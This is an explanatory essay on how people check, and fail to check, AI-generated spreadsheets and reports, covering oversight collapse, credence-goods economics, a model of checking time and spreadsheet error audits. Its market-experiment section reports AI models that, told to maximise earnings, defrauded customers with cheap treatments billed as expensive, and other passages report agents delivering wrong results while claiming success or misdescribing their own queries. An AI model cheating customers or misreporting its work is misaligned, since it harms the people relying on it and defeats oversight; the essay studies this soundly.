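# AI analyses for readers who cannot check them: how oversight fails and who should verify

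## What it takes to check an AI's analysis, and who cannot do it

An AI analysis is a spreadsheet, forecast, dashboard or written report whose figures come wholly or largely from an AI system. People who could not have produced such work themselves now request it in plain language and base decisions on it, though some of it is wrong. Verification means finding out whether the work is correct by redoing it, tracing it to its sources or testing it against something known. The usual safeguard is a person who reviews the output before anyone uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 AI systems in use and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The law also relies on human review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as summarised in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people who can detect and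 address anomalies. How many errors reviewers catch depends on what information they have and what they can do with it.

### How an AI system answers a question about data

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. If a user uploads a sales file and asks for revenue by shop, the model can write a short program or a set of spreadsheet formulas to calculate it. The software around the model runs the program on the file and returns the output, which the model then describes in ordinary sentences, often with a chart. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes the product as handling some data questions this way, using programs written in Python.

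Many current tools repeat this cycle, choosing each step based on the last result. Such tools are AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent roughly as a system that can plan towards a goal, carry out a task in several steps and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, with little or no human oversight.

The user mostly sees a description of the analysis. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied users who state a task, have the AI system write and run code, and then read an explanation of the approach and the results. The code may also be easy to open. The University of Maine's help page *ChatGPT* tells readers that they can select "View Analysis" when that option appears in a response. But the user has to think to look and be able to read Python. In one of Virk and Liu's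 examples, the code included the name of a function that does not exist, which a reader could not have discovered from the accompanying text. This was a hallucination, meaning inaccurate or misleading information that an AI model presents as fact.

The description is also not independent evidence about the code, since the same model wrote both. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an explanation that described trial accounts as excluded from the analysis when the query that ran had included them. A polished explanation can even make checking less accurate. In the experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were right. Explanations written by a language model sped them up, but also led them to rely more on the answers and made them worse at detecting wrong ones.

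### Three shops

An invented example shows what a check requires. An owner of three shops, A, B and C, asks an AI tool for last year's revenue by shop and product type. The sales table has one row per sale, with the shop, a product code and the amount. A separate product table gives the product type for each code. The tool combines the tables by writing a join, an instruction that matches rows in one table with rows in another that share a value.

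One product appears twice in the product table because an employee entered it again after a change of supplier. Only Shop C sells this product, and sales of it came to 30 thousand. The join pairs each sale with both entries, so each sale appears twice in the combined table and the program counts the 30 thousand twice.

| | True revenue (thousands) | Revenue in the AI analysis (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
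| Shop A | 100 | 100 |
| Shop B | 80 | 80 |
| Shop C | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 240 | 270 |

The program runs without an error message. The chart's three bars have believable heights, and its figures add up to the total beneath. But an owner who wants to close the weakest shop will now close B instead of C.

The mistake could be found using the code, the raw data or an independent total. The code helps less than one might expect, because the line with the join is correct whenever each product has a single entry. A reader must also suspect duplicates and look for them, or compare the number of rows before and after the join. The raw data would help more, since anyone who can filter a spreadsheet can pick out Shop C's rows in the sales table, add up the amounts and get 60. The easiest check uses an independent total, say from the card terminals and the till records, that comes to 240. Comparing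 a total in an analysis with an independent figure that it must equal is called reconciliation, and here it takes one subtraction. The owner would learn that the analysis's total is 30 thousand too high, but not where the error is.

Reconciliation also misses errors that leave the total unchanged. If the tool had moved 30 thousand from Shop B to Shop C, the total would still be 240. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) uses a related case, in which a software tool gives an agent a plausible amount for the wrong store, although the source table still has the right pairing. The owner can then rely only on their own sense of the business. An owner who works in the shop might well notice an overstatement of half, as in Shop C, but probably not one of 5%.

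Mistakes of this kind are common. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) lists errors in the reference answers meant for marking AI systems' answers to a set of database questions. The errors include wrong or missing joins, wrong groupings and failure to account for duplicated values in sums.

*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) defines a silent failure as one in which a data agent finishes its task without raising an error, but its output is incorrect or incomplete. This may be how agents usually fail. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports an audit of an agent that checked its own work in repeated rounds. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (69.8%) delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure.

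### Cannot check, does not check, cannot tell

"Nobody checked it" can describe three different situations, and people often run them together.

In the first case, the reader cannot check the analysis. The owner has no code, sales file or independent total, or has them all but lacks the skill or time to use them. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that in organisations, review capacity grows slowly while output is easy to expand, and that review becomes nominal when output persistently exceeds that capacity. A reviewer who needs half an hour per report and has forty hours a week for it can review eighty reports a week. If two hundred arrive, at least 120 go through without a proper review, however conscientious the reviewer is.

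In other cases, the reader could check the analysis but doesn't. For example, a business owner might have the till records in a drawer and never open it. Automation bias explains some of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny of their output. But not checking can also be a sensible decision when little depends on the answer.

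The last possibility is that the reader checks the analysis but cannot tell that it is wrong. The owner confirms that the bars match the figures and that the figures add up to 270, then asks the tool to check its work, and the tool replies that all is well. All three checks would have come out the same if the analysis had been right.

The clearest evidence for distinguishing the three comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python six short tasks each and a coding agent to do them. In two of the six, the agent's program contained a seeded error, one that researchers plant to measure detection, and the automatic checks supplied with the task did not expose it. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. In one billing task, the program ignored refunds instead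 of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have shown this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

Of 71 such tasks with usable results, participants fixed the code in 28 and handed over faulty code in the other 43. In six of those 43, the participant did nothing beyond the supplied check. In 23, the participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the program. In five, the participant tested for a plausible risk unrelated to the fault. In another five, the participant's tests exposed the fault, but the participant did not understand the output. In the last four, the participant recognised the fault but did not manage to repair it. So in 33 of the 43 cases, the participant went beyond the supplied check but missed the fault. The line between checking and not checking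 is not sharp, since some of the generic checks may have been half-hearted (one participant said that the tasks felt low stakes and did not seem to warrant much effort). Still, a remedy aimed only at people who skip the check would have applied to few of these cases.

The participants mostly did not know they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Between the two rounds of the experiment, the researchers showed them how their first three programs had fared, and the share of faults they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They did some extra checking on about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but in the second they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice may have contributed to this improvement.

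These participants had the code, a written statement of the requirements and a place to run tests, all of which the shop owner lacks. Skill still mattered, as the six beginners fixed 16.7% of the faults and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. Both groups are tiny, and results varied widely with the fault, from 8% fixed in one task to 75% in another, so these percentages won't carry over to spreadsheets, though the pattern probably will. When Virk and Liu showed marketing and sales professionals only descriptions of AI analyses, they also frequently missed critical flaws.

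Better displays do not automatically help people who cannot tell whether an analysis is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and an agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and reported more confidence, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

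### When a review has stopped working

Oversight collapse occurs when a person is nominally responsible for catching errors, but their review no longer changes how many get through. An escaped error is one that is still in the work when somebody uses it. If ten errors escape with the reviewer in place and ten would escape without one, oversight has collapsed, even if the reviewer signed off on the work.

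A reviewer can fail this test by finding no problems, or by being unable to act on the ones they find. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise that something needs doing and the control to do it. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The two approaches differ on an able accountant who has the time and the records but signs without reading. This review fails by the first standard because it does nothing to reduce harm,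 but it falls outside the second definition because the accountant has the capacity to judge.

Approval records cannot show whether a review works. If a manager approves twelve monthly reports unchanged, the reports may have been right or the manager may not have looked, and Kasneci and Kasneci caution against conflating the two. Removing the review would change nothing in either case, so asking what would change without it is informative only when the work contains errors. They therefore propose, among other measures, tracking a reviewer's detection rate, the share of deliberately planted errors that the reviewer finds. A review with a detection rate of zero can still reduce errors, because an analyst who expects a reader may take more care. An AI tool that runs the same way whether or not anyone will read its output gives no such benefit.

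### Two routes to the reader

The end reader is the person who uses an analysis to make a decision but did not produce it. AI-assisted work reaches this reader in two ways.

On the direct route, the end reader puts the question to an AI tool. The companies that sell such tools encourage this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for data analysis*, for example, offers analysis to anyone, "without needing advanced technical skills". It lists combining datasets, the step that went wrong for Shop C, among the chores the tool simplifies. But OpenAI's help page tells users to review the generated code, the outputs and the assumptions before relying on a result. Someone without the technical skills can use the tool but can't do this review. They do at least know that an AI system did the work, and they may have the data.

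The other route runs through an intermediary, a professional or firm that passes AI-assisted work on to an end reader, such as an accountant, a consultancy or an in-house analyst. An intermediary is often far better placed than the end reader to verify the work. The shop owner's accountant has the ledger and could reconcile 270 against 240 in a minute, but the owner usually cannot tell whether the accountant did. The owner receives a finished document with a professional's name on it, typically without code or data and perhaps without any mention of AI. Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it, and for many end readers an analysis is one. Checking can also fail twice, when the accountant trusts the tool and the owner trusts the accountant.

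### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show when checking is worth the effort and when people will predictably stop doing it, if its assumptions hold. Counts of spreadsheet errors measure how much is wrong before anyone checks, but give little evidence about who would have noticed. Studies of chart reading isolate the mistakes readers make even when the figures are right.

Only experiments with seeded errors can measure a detection rate directly, because the researchers know which errors were there to find, but such experiments are artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for consisting mostly of controlled studies of artificial verification tasks or conceptual argument, with little observation of people at work. Usage logs, surveys and interviews fill part of that gap. They can show that people check and how they do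 it. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), for example, data visualisation practitioners describe spot checks and comparisons of minimum and maximum values. But these sources seldom show whether a check would have caught an error.

Published failures prove that faulty work gets past reviewers with reputations at stake. They cannot show how often this happens, because the errors nobody found are missing from the record. Inspections of auditors are more systematic. An outside inspector reopens the file and checks whether the work supports the opinion the auditor signed.

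The main evidence about the AI systems themselves comes from benchmarks, which are standardised tests that compare systems on a fixed set of tasks. A benchmark gives exact error rates on those tasks if its answer key is right, but the rates quickly become outdated as new models appear. Findings about human attention should stay valid for longer.

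## The economics and mathematics of checking

### Buying what one cannot judge

Long before AI systems wrote reports, economists studied buyers who cannot judge what they have bought. They had already distinguished goods that buyers can judge before paying, such as a coat, from goods they can judge only after use, such as wine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after use. Repair services are the typical example, since a driver whose car runs again may never learn whether it needed the new engine or only an adjustment to the old one.

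*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways an expert can exploit a customer who cannot check the expert's work. Undertreatment means giving a cheap service to someone who needs an expensive one. Overtreatment means giving an expensive service to someone who needs a cheap one. Overcharging means billing for more than the expert did. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

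An accountant who bills the shop owner for a full check of the revenue figures but only glances at them is undertreating and overcharging. The owner is in a worse position than the driver, who can detect undertreatment when the car still won't start, because a wrong revenue figure looks just like a right one. An owner who closes Shop B will also never see what would have happened if they had closed Shop C instead.

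Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that market competition can deter fraud if customers are alike, taking a diagnosis to another expert is costly, and customers have at least one of two protections. Under liability, the expert must provide a service that solves the problem. Under verifiability, the customer can confirm which service they received, as when a mechanic hands over the replaced part, but not whether they needed it. Despite the similar name, verifiability is much weaker than verification, since a log might prove that an accountant opened the ledger without proving that the figures are right.

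### A market with numbers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, models such a market with specific numbers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and does not know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the customer. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves both kinds of problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small kind. The expert learns which problem the customer has, for free and without error. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

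If experts are honest, half the treatments cost 6 and half cost 2, so the average cost is 4. Every customer gets a solution worth 10, which leaves an average surplus of 6 for customer and expert to share. With no rule in place, a selfish expert earns the most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Half the customers then get 10 and half get nothing, an average of 5. Subtracting the cost of 2 leaves a surplus of 3, half the surplus from honest treatment.

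Customers who expect this will still come if the price is low enough. At a price of 3 they expect to gain 2, which is better than 1.6, but at a price of 4 they expect to gain only 1, so they stay away. Competition should therefore hold the price at 3, and the expert earns 1.

In theory, either liability or verifiability restores the full surplus of 6. Liable experts must solve big problems, so they charge everyone 5, losing 1 on each big problem and gaining 3 on each small one. Under verifiability, experts must charge the price of the treatment they gave. Competing experts then charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They earn 1 either way, so they have no reason to choose the wrong treatment.

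When 936 people played this market in an experiment, however, only liability worked well. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, varied liability, verifiability, competition between sellers and the chance to build a reputation. Liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, and verifiability had at best a minor one. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it did not raise efficiency, because sellers often provided less than buyers needed.

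Erlei ran the market with about 300 people as experts and about 300 as customers. In a further experiment, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human experts and had instructions to maximise the expert's earnings. One version had only the rules of the game, and two others also had records of 300 earlier decisions by AI or human players. The table shows efficiency, a group's actual income divided by the most it could have earned.

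| | Human experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.61 | 0.37–0.38 |
| Verifiability | 0.65 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Liability | 0.84 | 0.83–0.84 |

AI experts did worse without liability partly because customers avoided them. With no rule, 66% of customers approached a human expert, but only 44% to 50% approached an AI expert. The AI experts also cheated more. About 30% of the human experts intended to defraud at least one customer, although all would have profited from it. The AI experts gave every customer the cheap treatment unless they were liable.

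The version with records of human decisions behaved worse under verifiability. It copied the human habit of setting prices that earn the same profit on both treatments, which customers could take as a sign of honesty. Customers approached it as often as they approached human experts, but it undertreated every customer with a big problem.

Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to the AI model, and most did. When experts could choose the AI's objective and customers could see the choice, many customers went to experts whose AI was instructed to maximise the joint earnings of expert and customer. Efficiency with no rule then reached 0.74, compared with 0.51 or 0.52 when customers could not see the objective or when experts could choose only self-interest.

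The problem persisted with a newer model. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets with GPT-5.1 as both experts and customers. When each expert and customer met only once, trade mostly collapsed unless experts were liable or were instructed to maximise joint earnings. Over 16 rounds, falling prices brought customers in, but experts kept cheating unless they were instructed to consider the customer. Verifiability did no better than having no rule.

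In all these experiments, liability removed the option of undertreating. Real liability is weaker because it depends on someone noticing the failure and proving it.

The experiments are also about cheating, but an AI system can be wrong without any motive to cheat. The tool that counted Shop C's sales twice gained nothing by it. In Erlei's market the diagnosis is always right, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer explicitly leave out differences in experts' ability and effort that customers cannot observe. Prices that remove the motive to cheat would not have prevented the double counting. The theory fits the intermediary better, because an accountant who skips a check saves time but leaves the client worse off. Honest errors require a different theory, about how long to search for an error that may not exist.

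### How long it pays to look

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers such a theory and credits the underlying mathematics to Koopman, whose work on search appeared in a US Navy report in 1946 and a paper in 1957. Suppose an analysis contains an error with probability q. If the error is there, each further minute of looking is as likely to turn it up as the minute before. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then

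1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time this reader needs to find an error that is present. With κ = 5, a reader finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten.

An error that the reader finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes to deal with later. The reader chooses V to make the expected total as small as possible:

V + q[(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + e^(−V/κ)c].

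Looking is most productive at the start, when each minute saves q(c − R)/κ minutes of expected later cost. If that is less than one minute, the reader should not begin. Checking therefore pays only if q exceeds the threshold

q† = κ/(c − R).

Above the threshold, the reader should keep checking until another minute of checking saves exactly one minute. This point comes after κ ln(q/q†) minutes, when the share of analyses that still contain an error is q†.

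Suppose a repair takes 10 minutes, an escaped error wastes 600 minutes, and one analysis in ten is wrong. For an expert with κ = 5, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%, so the expert checks for about 12 minutes and lets 0.85% through. For a lay reader with κ = 100, the threshold is 100/590, or 17%. A minute of checking saves this reader only 0.59 minutes, so it is rational to check nothing, and all 10% get through. Lijo uses κ = 5 as an illustration, and κ = 100 is also invented, to make the contrast clear.

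A lay reader who skips the check isn't necessarily lazy or gullible. They would start checking if a missed error lost them more than 1,010 minutes, or if somebody gave them a faster check. An independent total might reduce κ to 1 for errors that change the total. The reader would then spend about four minutes on the check, and only 0.17% of analyses would still contain such an error.

A more accurate AI system saves time for experts who already check its analyses, but it doesn't reduce the share that go out with an error. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the expert's check shortens from 12 minutes to less than one, while the share of analyses that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. For lay readers, who cannot check, that share falls from 10% to 1%.

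### Errors a reader would not recognise

Lijo's reader will find any error eventually. Some of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would not have, since their own tests exposed the fault and they did not understand what they saw. An extension that is not in Lijo's paper allows for this. Suppose a reader can recognise only a share m of errors. The others escape however long the reader looks. Recognisable errors occur at a rate of mq, so checking pays if mq is greater than q†, and the reader stops when recognisable errors remain in a share q† of analyses. In total, the escaped errors are

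q(1 − m) + q†.

With m = 0.3, κ = 5 and q = 10%, this is 7% plus 0.85%, or about 7.85%. The table compares this reader with the others. The last column adds up the expected minutes spent on checking, repairs and escaped errors.

| Reader | κ | Share of errors recognised | Minutes of checking | Analyses with an escaped error | Expected cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5 | 100% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18 |
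| Slow lay reader | 100 | 100% | 0 | 10% | 60 |
| Reader who knows their limits | 5 | 30% | 6.3 | 7.85% | 54 |
| Reader who believes they recognise everything | 5 | 30% | 12.3 | 7.25% | 56 |

The overconfident reader checks for as long as the expert and expects the same result, but the share of analyses with an undetected error is more than eight times as high as they believe. They check for six minutes longer than the reader who knows their limits, which lowers that share by only 0.6 percentage points. Teaching such people what to look for, or giving them a test that exposes errors in a form they can recognise, would do more than telling them to check for longer, which would achieve little.

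More accurate AI also helps these readers more than it helps the expert. If q falls from 10% to 5%, the reader who knows their limits lets through 4.35% instead of 7.85%.

The three reasons for a missing or useless check correspond to different parts of the formula. People who cannot check have a high κ, and people who cannot tell have a low m. People who could check but don't may have little to lose from an error, or may underestimate how common errors are.

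### Trusting the system too much

Few readers know q, so most have to guess it. To be 95% confident that q is below the expert's threshold of 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 analyses of the same kind and find no errors.

If a reader underestimates the error rate by a factor f but still does some checking, f times as many errors escape, and the expected loss per analysis rises by κ(f − 1 − ln f) minutes. Suppose an expert believes that 1% of analyses are wrong when 10% are. The expert checks each one for less than a minute, and 8.5% of analyses go out with an error. This saves about 12 minutes of checking and repairs per analysis, but the harm from the extra errors turns that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. An expert who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes, so when the rate is uncertain, it is better to overestimate it.

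The formula for detection affects the size of the losses but not their direction. No matter how the chance of finding an error grows with time spent checking, a reader who expects fewer errors will not check more, and will not let fewer errors through. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not on people.

Some human data fit the prediction without proving it. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because the AI model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% were right. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. The time saved was worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Too much trust in the AI would explain the result, but so would a sensible decision not to check much when little was at stake.

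The simplified model assumes that an analysis has at most one error that matters, that every repair is sound, that readers decide in advance how long to look, and that they never object to something correct. The assumption about timing matters little, since at an error rate of 10% the escape rate is 0.77% if readers stop at the first error they find, rather than 0.85%. The assumptions about repairs and mistaken objections are less plausible for lay readers, who may "correct" a figure that was right.

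The largest simplification may be the assumption that the person checking takes the whole loss from an escaped error into account. Suppose an accountant with κ = 5 bears only 60 of the 600 minutes lost, and the client bears the rest. The accountant's threshold is then 5/50, or 10%. If one analysis in ten is wrong, the accountant gains nothing by checking, and every error reaches the client.

### When skipping the check pays

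*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes this split between who saves and who pays in a theory of the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is the verifier's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is right, divided by the verifier's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a compile error and years for a venture capital investment.

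A firm automates a task if doing so is cheaper than human labour, and it can afford to verify the result if verification costs no more than its budget for it. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

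In the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm can gain by using AI output that nobody verifies, even if this makes society as a whole worse off. The firm keeps the savings, while others bear much of the harm when something goes wrong.

Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, while the supply of experienced verifiers may shrink because people used to gain that experience by doing the routine work that AI systems now do. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms. This suggests there are fewer beginners in those occupations, but it doesn't yet show that there are fewer competent verifiers. Hiring the best experts may not solve the problem, because verification costs more if pay rises faster with experience than working speed does.

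The forecast assumes that verification remains tied to human time and experience, and the model partly builds this in. Computing power lowers the cost of automation in the model's main formulas but does not appear in the formula for human verification. Catalini and colleagues also classify any check that can itself be measured, such as an automatic software test, as execution rather than verification. A program that compared the number of rows before and after the join would have exposed the problem at Shop C for almost nothing, but it would count as more automation. In this theory, verification means only the checking that machines cannot yet do, and the theory does not show how much of the checking of an ordinary spreadsheet falls into that category.

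The theory allows AI systems to check other AI systems, at a cost that approaches zero as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues argue that this creates false confidence, because a checker with the same design as the system it checks will miss the same errors. They represent this danger as a penalty, which they assume is much greater than 1 but do not estimate from data. Shared blind spots are a reasonable worry when one language model checks another's report, but less so when a program compares a total with card-terminal records, which do not come from a language model. Catalini and colleagues also accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs and predictions of how proteins fold, are far easier to check than to understand.

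Their premise is more convincing when the truth is unrecorded or becomes known only later. No computer can tell from the sales file alone whether the owner wanted revenue before or after refunds. Anyone with access to the records can check last year's total takings now, but the owner will learn whether a forecast of a fourth shop's earnings was right only after opening the shop. Before then, a program can check the arithmetic and test the method on past sales.

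## Spreadsheets: how often people and AI systems get them wrong

How long an analysis is worth checking depends partly on how often such analyses are wrong. Auditors have counted errors in finished spreadsheets since the 1980s, and benchmarks now provide counts for AI systems. A spreadsheet file, or workbook, has one or more sheets of cells. Each cell holds a label, a typed number or a formula that calculates a number from other cells. A formula cell normally shows only its result, so a wrong formula looks the same as a right one.

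### Workbooks that people built

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) compiles field audits, which inspect workbooks that organisations actually use. The audits from 1997 onwards found errors in 49 of 54 workbooks (91%). Most of these audits ignored minor errors. The accounting firm Coopers and Lybrand counted a workbook only if it was off by at least 5%, KPMG counted only major errors, and British tax auditors counted only errors that meant more tax was due. Two older audits found errors in only 21% of 19 workbooks and 11% of 273, but Panko notes that most of the older audits used techniques unlikely to catch a majority of errors.

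Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as an error. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, complain that most of the sources behind them give little or no information about what they counted or how the auditors searched. In 2003, consultants who audit spreadsheets told Panko that about 5% had serious errors, whereas KPMG had reported major errors in 91% of 22 workbooks. Clients may also be more likely to pay for an audit when they already doubt a workbook.

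*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) later reported errors in 94% of 85 workbooks. But according to Powell and colleagues, the study that supplied 30 of those workbooks recorded auditors' queries about first versions, which were then revised six times on average. Without those 30, 50 of 55 workbooks had errors, which is again 91%.

*Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) reports a better-documented count. The researchers trained students and recent graduates to audit 50 workbooks from companies, public bodies and websites. The auditors ran two error-finding programs and then reviewed the remaining formulas themselves. They recorded each mistake once, as an error instance, and also counted the cells it affected. If an employee writes a formula that leaves out one shop and copies it across twelve months, that is one instance and twelve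 cells. The researchers also separated wrong results from poor practices, such as typing a tax rate inside a formula instead of in its own labelled cell.

| | All errors, including poor practices | Wrong results only |
|---|---|---|
| Workbooks with at least one | 47 of 50 (94%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Error instances | 483 | 281 |
| Cells affected | 4,855 | 2,353 |
| Share of all 270,722 formulas | 1.79% | 0.87% |

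A small share of wrong formulas can spoil most workbooks because calculations build on one another. If each formula has an independent chance p of being wrong, then a result that depends on n formulas has at least one error behind it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each formula independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 22% in a workbook with 25 formulas and 63% in one with 100. Panko uses this argument to explain why the audits find so many faulty workbooks. Real errors, however, cluster in some workbooks. In 34 of the 50 workbooks, fewer than 2% of formulas gave wrong results, while in the worst workbook 17% did.

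These figures are probably too low. The auditors had no contact with the people who built the workbooks, so they let suspicious formulas pass when they could not be sure of an error. They also had no way to check most of the typed-in data or to notice that a workbook answered the wrong question. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, had expected to find errors by changing the inputs and watching the outputs, but this helped little because in many workbooks it was hard to tell which numbers were inputs and which were outputs.

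### From a wrong cell to a wrong decision

Even if about 90% of workbooks contain errors, the share of decisions based on them that are wrong may be lower, because many errors never affect a number that matters. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) examined 25 workbooks from five organisations and found that many errors changed no results. Those that did often affected unimportant parts of the workbook, though a few had large effects on key figures.

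Later accounts of this study give different counts. In both, the auditors put 381 suspected errors to the developers. According to *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), the developers confirmed 117, of which 70 changed a result. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008), which reproduces a table of the results, gives 177 and 79. In both versions, the largest error changed a figure by at least $100 million, and the developers rejected more than half of the auditors' suspicions. The developers may have rejected some in self-defence, but many were presumably false alarms. One of the five organisations submitted five workbooks with no confirmed errors, so errors are not inevitable.

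Decisions also depend on the people who use the workbook. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts in companies, non-profits and public bodies. All but one had come across spreadsheet errors. Of the 44 whose views the researchers could classify, 25 considered such errors a significant threat to decisions. Ten used spreadsheets to inform decisions but were not particularly worried, and nine did not use them very directly for decisions.

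Those who were not worried had reasons related to how the spreadsheets were used. Most of their spreadsheets described a situation, such as the size of the investment a project would need, without recommending an action, and managers then weighed the figures against their own experience. Many decisions also developed over months of oversight, so no single figure determined the outcome. These safeguards were weakest where nobody exercised judgement, such as when a spreadsheet generated bills automatically.

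This protection relies on someone noticing that a figure looks odd. Of the 45 interviewees, 43 used a "sniff test", a quick look at the bottom line to see if it was plausible, while 13% ran test cases and 7% used auditing software. One analyst found an error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a presentation to the board. A formula pointed to a blank cell, which cut out a large part of the analysis, and the result had passed many sniff tests. A non-profit relied for several years on a faulty return-on-investment worksheet, which affected contracts worth about $10 million. At least eight interviewees said that important spreadsheets sometimes got less review than others because they were urgent or confidential, or because a senior executive had built them alone.

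Caulkins and colleagues chose interviewees they expected to be frank, but even frank people cannot report errors they never discovered. The interviewees also knew their organisations well, whereas someone who asks an AI tool about an unfamiliar market has little experience to check the answer against.

Powell and colleagues repeat a report, collected by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, of a school that lost £30,000 because it underestimated its budget. Somebody had entered numbers as text. A spreadsheet displays the same digits either way, but its sum function skips text. Suppose, for example, that a budget had four lines of £50,000, £40,000, £30,000 and £20,000, and that the third was text. The total would be £110,000 instead of £140,000. Anyone who added up the four figures would find the error, but few people check a computer's addition. Some people enter numbers as text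 deliberately. Panko mentions software for tax auditors that looks for numbers which a taxpayer has turned into text, and aligned like the others, to lower a column's total.

### How many errors inspectors find

Panko counts nine spreadsheet inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, who found 60% of the errors on average.

In two experiments by Galletta and colleagues, inspectors found about 55% of the seeded errors in the first and 50% in the second. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports that certified accountants caught slightly more errors than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users caught no more than inexperienced ones. In the second experiment, participants who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the resulting numbers, so giving readers access to the formulas does not guarantee that they will find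 more errors.

Some errors are also harder to spot than the averages suggest. Panko describes an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying complexity, and none found them all. Fewer than 60% found the easiest, and fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest. Omissions are especially hard to detect, because an inspector who reads every cell still sees nothing wrong.

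Several inspectors find more errors than one. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports a 1999 experiment by Panko in which people found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups of three. If the three had missed errors independently, they would have found 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors, and critics fear the same problem when one AI system checks another. Discussion seems to add little, since *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) pooled the findings of people who had worked separately and estimated that three of them would correct 81%. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), most of the gain from teams comes from the kinds of error that individuals find hardest to detect.

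Thorough inspection is slow. Panko's students needed about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with some 20 unique formulas (those not copied from others). The 30 models whose first versions drew so many queries averaged 2,182 unique formulas each. At the students' pace, one inspector would need about 82 hours for such a model, and a group of three would need a combined 246 hours.

Telling inspectors what to look for has produced mixed results. Purser and Chadwick gave students and professionals a classification of error types between two rounds of inspection. Powell and colleagues report that participants found more poor practices in the second round, but fewer of the errors that made numbers wrong. The classification may have drawn their attention to faults that were easy to name.

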